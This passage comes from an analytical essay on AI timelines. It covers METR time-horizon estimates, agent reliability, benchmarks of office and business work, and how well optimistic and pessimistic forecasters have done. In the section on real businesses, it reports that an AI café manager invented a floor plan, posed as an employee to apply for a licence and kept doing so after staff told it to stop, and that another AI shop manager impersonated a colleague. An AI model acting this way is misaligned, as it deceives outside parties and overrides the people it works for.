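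A lower k raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. With a k of 0.6, Opus 4.5's predicted 80% horizon falls from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to the measured 27. Its 99% horizon falls from 4 minutes to 15 seconds, and the predicted wait for 99% reliability grows from two years to nearly three and a half. But METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. At the recent pace, a twentyfold difference equals about 17 months of progress. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because estimating them would require many more very short tasks.

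Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the failure rate may only appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. The agent completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If the failure rate were the same across all tasks, it would complete 35% of two-hour tasks. It actually completes 47%, because nearly all its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

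Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the rate falls as a task goes on, double successes on one-hour tasks should be rarer than single successes on two-hour tasks. In METR's data they are more common. For a typical leading model, two successes on a one-hour task are about as likely as one success on a task of 80 to 85 minutes.

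Taken literally, this means agents become *more* likely to fail as they go on, perhaps because their mistakes compound. It could also mean that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to do it. Zhao can't tell which from METR's data, and the result disappears in the newer data when he uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. Ord's reason for revising his model now looks weak, though the original model still failed its test on Opus 4.5.

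### A third always, a third never

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Wiblin describes this split as METR's rule of thumb for tasks near a model's 50% horizon.

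If an agent had even odds of completing every task, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. With METR's split into thirds (always completed, never completed and mixed), and even odds on the mixed third, the figure would be only 66%, because more attempts don't help with tasks the agent never completes. But the agent's successes are easier to repeat than the headline figure suggests, and a company that could recognise the reliable third in advance could hand over that work today.

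Across METR's data, repeated attempts seem to usually have the same outcome. Zhao reports that Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request. Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail, and safety is how much damage its failures do. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only a little while capability had improved a lot. The paper came out in February, before Mythos.

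An employer can manage a worker who fails one time in ten but admits when she is stuck. An agent that fails as often and hands in wrong answers as finished work is much harder to use. But in the data Ord used, the professionals METR hired completed only about half of the tasks at the 90-minute mark, so a 99% success rate is too strict a standard for work in which people don't reach it either.

### From office tasks to a café

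Tests of AI on office and business work range from short assignments to real companies, and AI generally does worse as the work becomes more realistic. Most of the figures below come from Wiblin and date from early July 2026.

OpenAI's GDPval is the tidiest of these tests. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers, wrote assignments with clear instructions, and graders compare AI's answers with those of human experts. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time. By July, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, AI systems did the later grading, and human graders might have been less generous. GDPval also tests single assignments, so a model could do extremely well on it without being able to decide which assignment matters most this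 week.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a whole job. A model gets $500 and a vending machine and has to make as much money as it can. Models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. Andon Labs, which built the test, thinks a good human player would make over $60,000. The best strategy is rather odd, because it involves talking suppliers into nearly free stock and selling only high-margin goods. Some newer models earn less because their developers have trained them not to use ruthless tactics.

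AA-Briefcase, where Fable finished everything in only about 3% of its month-long tasks, is closer to ordinary office work.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Each project had taken a freelancer 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. The result is for agents available in October 2025, just before programmers began trusting agents with whole projects. Many of the projects involve images, sound or 3D models, which METR's software tasks mostly don't.

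Andon Labs has gone furthest by putting AI in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also orders the food and coffee, but sometimes misses the deadline, leaving the café with nothing to sell. It bought 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them, and submitted an invented floor plan when it applied for outdoor seating. It posed as an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. After two months the café had sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

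A San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based system, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term planning. The losses alone don't prove much, because most new cafés fail under human managers too and no human ran a shop with the same rent and starting money. The pattern of mistakes is more informative, because Luna impersonated a colleague twice, which few human managers would do.

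Newer models still do better on tidy tasks than on realistic work. Even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

### Is the gap closing?

Everyone in the debate agrees that AI is worse at messy work than at clean work, and Wiblin thinks it is improving at both. Forecasters need to know where it is improving faster. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions about timelines, and he knows of no test that can answer it. A tenfold rise in final vending-machine balances and a jump from 40% to 95% on GDPval are both large gains, but they are measured in different units and can't be compared directly.

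Human working time could serve as the unit, and then the size of the gap would matter much less than the growth rates. Suppose that AI's 50% horizon on messy tasks was fifty times shorter than its 12-hour horizon on clean ones in February 2026, or about 14 minutes. If the clean horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in mid-2027. The messy horizon gets there much later, and the date depends on how fast it doubles:

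| Doubling time for messy work | The gap | AI manages a month of messy work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Narrows | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | Stays at fifty times | Spring 2029 |
| 8 months | Widens | Mid-2032 |
| 12 months | Widens faster | Mid-2035 |

If the gap is steady or narrowing, even a fiftyfold disadvantage delays the forecast dates by only a year or two, which favours short timelines, whereas a widening gap favours long ones. Every date would be later still if AI also had to be highly reliable.

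The figure of fifty has some basis in evidence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. It also found that self-driving was improving much more slowly, with a doubling about every 20 months. In METR's original set of tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on the messier tasks but was improving on them about as fast as on the cleaner ones.

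Most of this evidence leans towards a steady gap, but it is limited because METR's messier tasks and the computer-use benchmarks still have answers that a program can check. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Companies can also train models on almost any task that a program can grade, so scores on a benchmark of such tasks may improve faster than performance on the work it is supposed to represent.

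### Does skill with checkable tasks spill over?

Companies improve models at mathematics and coding by having them make many attempts and reinforcing the ones that succeed. This needs fast feedback on each attempt, but a café manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was good, and may never know for certain.

Many people in the industry hoped in early 2025 that the skills would carry over anyway. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, explains that they had some reason to, because training models to follow instructions had already generalised surprisingly well. But reasoning mostly didn't generalise. The new reasoning models couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event, even though they were much better at logic and code. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline because it seemed to rule out one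 route to very rapid progress.

The better agents that arrived with Opus 4.5 don't establish that AI skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Wiblin attributes the improvement to training on the specific kinds of autonomous work involved, rather than to spillover from mathematics. The gains on Vending-Bench 2 are also ambiguous, because profits would rise whether models were becoming better at business in general or companies had trained them on business simulations.

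A cleaner test would measure whether each new model does better at messy work that no company has trained its models to do. Strong improvement would favour short timelines, because companies could keep training on problems with checkable answers and their models would get better at managing as a by-product. If models improved only at what companies had trained them to do, each messy skill would need its own training environment, and some jobs might offer too little feedback to build one. That would favour long timelines, unless AI could automate its own research first and find a better way to train.

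### A missing ability or a few more doublings?

Low scores on messy work today fit both short and long timelines. If each AA-Briefcase task had 20 requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 in only 3% of tasks. At 95% per requirement, it would complete 36% of tasks, and at 99%, it would complete 82%. A very low score could therefore become a high one within a year or two without any new kind of ability.

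But a model would also score 3% if it always met 19 of the requirements and met the last one, which needs good judgement about what the client wants, only 3% of the time. Improving its work on the other 19 would not raise its score. Wiblin's report that Fable does many parts of the tasks well fits both explanations equally well.

The arrival of useful coding agents in late 2025 supports the first one. Wiblin thinks the error rate per step had fallen low enough for long chains of steps to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it completes the task 90% of the time. Users experienced a sudden change, although the error rate may have been falling steadily for years.

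Other failures look more like a missing ability. People usually get much better at a job over their first few months, while a model quickly stops improving. In Vending-Bench 2, models don't work out an overall strategy for winning the game, and Luna, which manages a real shop, has the same weakness. Finishing each step more reliably wouldn't help a manager that never checks whether the shop is selling the right things. Even this ability could improve with scale, as coding over long periods apparently did.

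Forecasters could learn more from the pattern of failures than from the overall score. If a model fails at different requirements on each attempt, ordinary progress will probably fix much of the problem, but if it and newer models fail at the same ones every time, they are more likely to lack an ability. Forecasters could start with the one-third of METR's tasks that GPT-5 never completed and check whether later models have begun to complete them.

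## How accurate have optimists and pessimists been so far?

Forecasters who disagree about 2040 have also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026, many of which can now be checked. In October Todd reviewed 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone had been too pessimistic, meaning that they expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Mostly only the heads of AI companies expected too much, and even they weren't off by a lot. Todd thinks that anyone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. He says the figures he published in March 2025 for the end of 2026 were also too low. Other forecasting records mostly support his conclusion about what AI can do, but they are more mixed on its effects in the wider world.

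### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest collected its forecasts for 2025 around the end of 2024. Its 421 respondents were optimists by most standards. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI reports how they did on seven quantities:

| Quantity | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
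| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

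The respondents were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst miss was on Cybench, where some expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores in hacking, and others judged the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were already rising.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was right because it combined the two groups.

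The median revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey's organisers gave respondents an outdated starting point. Their $4.7 billion total used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold. From $6.4 billion, that would have given $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest is forecasting error, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

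Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of weapon, which seems to have been correct, but had also doubted that models could help non-experts much.

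People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for people with later dates, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily produce the difference between the two means (p = 0.39).

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) points out that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI later were just as accurate on the benchmarks, so the same reasoning would put the world on track for their dates too.

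The project's staff, who mostly have short timelines, did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat most respondents on Cybench and on public concern, which they expected to grow less than others did. They did worse on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than there was. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to share their names. Eli Lifland kept his rank anonymous because he was settling the outcomes.

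The AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January and added questions about how much AI speeds up programmers. It also included a question on the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In March, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be less than four months (*What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*). The 110 days reported in November would be just under four months, but the market resolves on data up to the end of December.

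### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger and more varied. Since June 2025 the institute has sent new questions every month to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it plans to continue for three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Any median from the panel leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

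The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the solution that Todd reports from September 2026 holds up, the experts were right to think it more likely than not, but the date probably surprised them a lot. Assuming the same chance each year, 60% over fifteen years implies only about 6% in the first year.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best AI would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts and superforecasters had done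 in its 2022 tournament.

This result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, though the conclusion may well be right. A reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and 14% would have been about two. Earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one. Even an AI that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six.

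The time-horizon forecasts of spring 2026 are harder to excuse. On 20 April the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how high it would go by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. METR's original seven-month doubling time would give almost exactly the experts' answer, while a four-month doubling time would give more than six hours. At least some of the panel may have been extending an out-of-date trend.

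The panel has become slightly more optimistic since it started. Its members rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Only 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

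### A question with no low answer

The institute's first interpretation of one of the panel's best-known results was wrong. In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The institute reported these predicted shares as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress.

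A critic objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecaster who is 51% sure that progress will be slow, and who expects everyone to recognize whichever outcome occurs, could reasonably predict that nearly 100% of the panel will choose "slow". If she were 49% sure, she might predict nearly 0%. Neither number would be close to the probability she actually gives to slow progress. The institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

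The critic also complained that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI does about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Respondents couldn't choose a future in which AI barely improves, which may have pulled their answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, that other questions on the panel allow for the full range, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That last point makes the scenario look less extreme, but it also means that respondents had very different ideas of what AI could do in 2025. This question is therefore a poor way to score the panel. The benchmark questions are narrower, but it will be clear who was right.

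### Marking *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month until it builds superintelligence at the end of 2027. Its authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. It reached that value in October, after about six months, or at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

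Averaging such figures within categories and then across them gave about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors thought was too many. In the scenario, the rapid takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the date to mid-2028.

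The percentage mixes several kinds of error. It is so low partly because of the authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. After they published, METR ran a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and the authors decided that the scenario's starting figure had been too high. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about equal to their old one for the beginning of that year, so comparing the two showed hardly any progress. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this reflects a change of mind about the level of the speed-up more than about how fast it was growing.

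The result also depends on which version of the forecast is graded. The 80% time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph they had published with a mistake in it.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put AI progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% for their own forecasts. The increase from 65% to 75% doesn't mean that progress had sped up, because they had changed what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one of the scenario's worst, which was that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85%. The actual score was 74.5%. They also dropped some predictions about computing power and began grading AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models.

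Much of the scenario can't be measured as a rate of progress. Its authors think they correctly predicted that coding agents would take off before other kinds, and that early 2026 would be about automating coding. They were wrong that one company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since the lead has been more like zero to two months. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

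The end of December will be a harder test. The central trajectory for *AI 2027* has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, or 120 hours, 35 times the expert panel's forecast of 3.4 hours. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months since METR measured Mythos in May, it will be around 12 hours. The experts' forecast would then be too low by a factor of three or four, and the scenario's too high by a factor of ten. The scenario could match the measured horizon at the start of the year and overshoot it by this much at the end because the scenario's curve gets steeper.

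### Dated claims by individuals

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions about AI, had settled five of them by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses appear first in this table, followed by claims that turned out too cautious:

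| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | They weren't |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI "increasingly likely" to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | It didn't |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Graded a miss, though programmers began handing agents whole projects that December |
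| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not by then; Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code a year later |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 |
| Redwood Research, late 2025 | METR's trend gives an 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | May 2026 |

Optimists score only one in five in the ledger, but its editors choose "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold. Pessimists often predict that something won't happen within a year or two, and such predictions are usually right but seldom make headlines. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, for example, forecasts that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. METR's November report on Anthropic is already relevant to the second forecast, but people could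 disagree for years about what counts as "meaningfully" self-improving.

Amodei deserves some credit for making a claim with a clear number and date, but the measure he chose is a poor guide to output. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic's staff estimated Claude sped up their work by only 20–40% in late 2025, when it was probably already writing most of their code.

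Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave this a probability of about 6% and proposed judging the forecast wrong if AI still can't run AI research without human help by July 2027. It also worked out what should happen before then if Anthropic was right, including research engineers working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September.

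The engineers say they are ahead of that schedule. In an internal survey in April, the average reported speed-up in coding was fourfold, and staff later gave METR a figure of twelvefold. Kokotajlo, however, estimated a speed-up of only twofold as of August. Whether Anthropic's prediction is on track therefore depends largely on how far one trusts its staff to judge their own productivity.

Some pessimists have changed their minds in public. One forecaster wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he still thinks his earlier claim was probably true when he made it. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

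Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence that she "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of $17 billion. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she withdrew the forecast as much too low. She guessed over 100 hours instead in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

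If the best models are still limited to tasks that take people about a working week at the end of December, her first forecast will have been too low and her revised one too high, though METR's new tasks make the comparison rough. She was also about 80% confident that AI wouldn't be able to write a paper for a top mathematics journal in 2026, which looks too pessimistic after what happened in May and October.

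Cotra also wrote Bio Anchors, the best-known slow forecast of the early 2020s, which estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits it with foreseeing that progress would come from computing power but describes its central date, in the 2050s, as no longer plausible. Cotra moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022. But only the parts of Bio Anchors about the early 2020s have been tested, so nobody can mark the original date wrong yet, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still giving 2050 in the spring.

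### Capability too low, social effects too high?

People often conclude from these records that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its effects on society. Forecasts of public concern about AI fit this pattern. The AI Digest respondents overestimated it threefold, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest error in *AI 2027*. The errors in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts also fit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but he expected AI to master Diplomacy about three years later than it did and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came.

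Revenue, the most important social effect that anyone has measured well, does not fit this pattern. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were far too low, and *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for OpenAI, slightly below the actual $20 billion. The use of AI at work does not fit either, since Todd found that it had also outrun most forecasts. Among capabilities, SWE-bench Verified is an exception in the other direction.

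The overestimated effects mostly depend on the attitudes of a very large number of people. An American can use AI every day and worry about it without naming it as the country's biggest problem, because it would have to outrank concerns such as the cost of living or immigration. AI revenue, by contrast, can grow enormously when a few thousand companies decide to spend more. This distinction fits the cases better than the one between "capability" and "society", but it was drawn after the results were known, so it needs testing on new cases.

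The revenue error may not last. For December 2026, Cotra predicted an annualized $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $131 billion by the end of November, so her forecast was again too low, but by much less.

### Bias is not calibration

All of these errors concern bias, the tendency to miss in one direction. A biased forecaster can still be well calibrated. If she always guesses too low but gives wide enough ranges, 80% of the outcomes will fall inside her 80% ranges. A forecaster who guesses too high as often as too low has no bias, but she is poorly calibrated if her ranges are so narrow that most outcomes fall outside them.

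Some AI Digest respondents gave 80% ranges, and about 77% of these 906 ranges contained the true value. The rate was 81% for the five benchmarks but only 58% for revenue. This suggests good calibration except on revenue, but the ranges cover only seven outcomes, so a single result can noticeably change how the group looks. If revenue had been $16 billion, most people's ranges would have contained it, and the group would have looked better with the same forecasts.

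Seven outcomes are far too few to measure calibration. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain 80% of outcomes will miss two or more out of seven about 42% of the time. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes will still get at least six of the seven right about 16% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take a little over 50 independent outcomes.

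Benchmark results aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on these five tend to rise together, perhaps because all of them partly measure the same underlying ability. If the hits and misses on *n* questions have a correlation of *r* with each other, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With seven questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because at that correlation the figure can never exceed two, however many questions there are. If each year brought two independent outcomes, a forecaster would need more than 25 years to establish her calibration, and by then most of the forecasts for AGI would have come due.

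## Can short-run results settle the long-run disagreement?

Forecasts for 2050 may take decades to check. But if people who forecast the next few years well also tended to agree about the distant future, everyone else could give their shared view more weight today. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether good short-run forecasters agree in this way.

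### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The researcher Rose Hadshar, who published its AI timelines with the institute, explains that participants worked through four stages in four months. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some questions would resolve within three years and others not until 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

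The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
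| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off every time. These results favour the experts, but probably by far less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the ratios between the two columns. That calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but better language models contributed to all four, and each ratio alone is only between 2 and 4.

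The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may simply expect a lot from the technology they study, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

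Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

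### Accuracy and views about 2100

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the views of the most accurate participants couldn't settle whether to worry about AI.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The accuracy scores mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone could understand AI unusually well and still score badly. The scores also depend heavily on luck. Suppose the same people's scores on two equally good sets of 38 questions would have a correlation of only 0.3. If true skill also had a correlation of 0.3 with views about risk, the measured correlation would be about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3). Even with all 169 participants, a standard test would miss a correlation that small more than 40% of the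 time.

The institute also tested views about risk, which can differ widely between people with similar timelines. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 87%. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. After dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of AGI, the experts' figure is still nearly seven times as high. Most of the disagreement about risk was therefore about what would happen after AGI arrived. Short-run accuracy could be related to views on when AGI will arrive without being related to views on what happens afterwards.

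The tournament could hardly have tested this, because only five AI experts answered the question about whether Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. They gave it a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%, a large difference about timelines that will resolve fairly soon.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation of the long-run forecasts. Four months of discussion had barely changed either side's views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and his co-authors suggest that people feel freer to look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will embarrass them soon.

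That would produce the pattern they found, but so would a sincere belief in sudden change. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it automates research has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The tournament's data are consistent with both explanations, though the overestimates of other people's worry fit the first one better.

### What is known about accuracy over decades

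Most evidence about forecasting skill covers much shorter periods than AI timelines. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that when the company Good Judgment compared superforecasters with other participants in an online forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast of AGI in 2050 covers a period about forty times as long.

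They also cite a rare study of longer forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. On some types of question, the experts' 25-year forecasts still beat a simple extrapolation of base rates, though they were much less accurate than their forecasts for two years or less. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

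This shows that forecasts 25 years ahead can contain some information. But Tetlock chose quantities that change slowly, which made them easier to forecast. Knowing in 1997 which governments wanted nuclear weapons would have helped an expert make forecasts for 2022, because most of those governments' circumstances changed little. AI forecasters disagree about whether the next 25 years will resemble the last 25 at all.

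In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the wider record of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, but he couldn't say how accurate such forecasts tend to be. Past forecasters had rarely given probabilities and had worded many predictions too vaguely to score. They had also left little indication of how hard the questions were, so a forecaster with more correct predictions may not have been more skilled.

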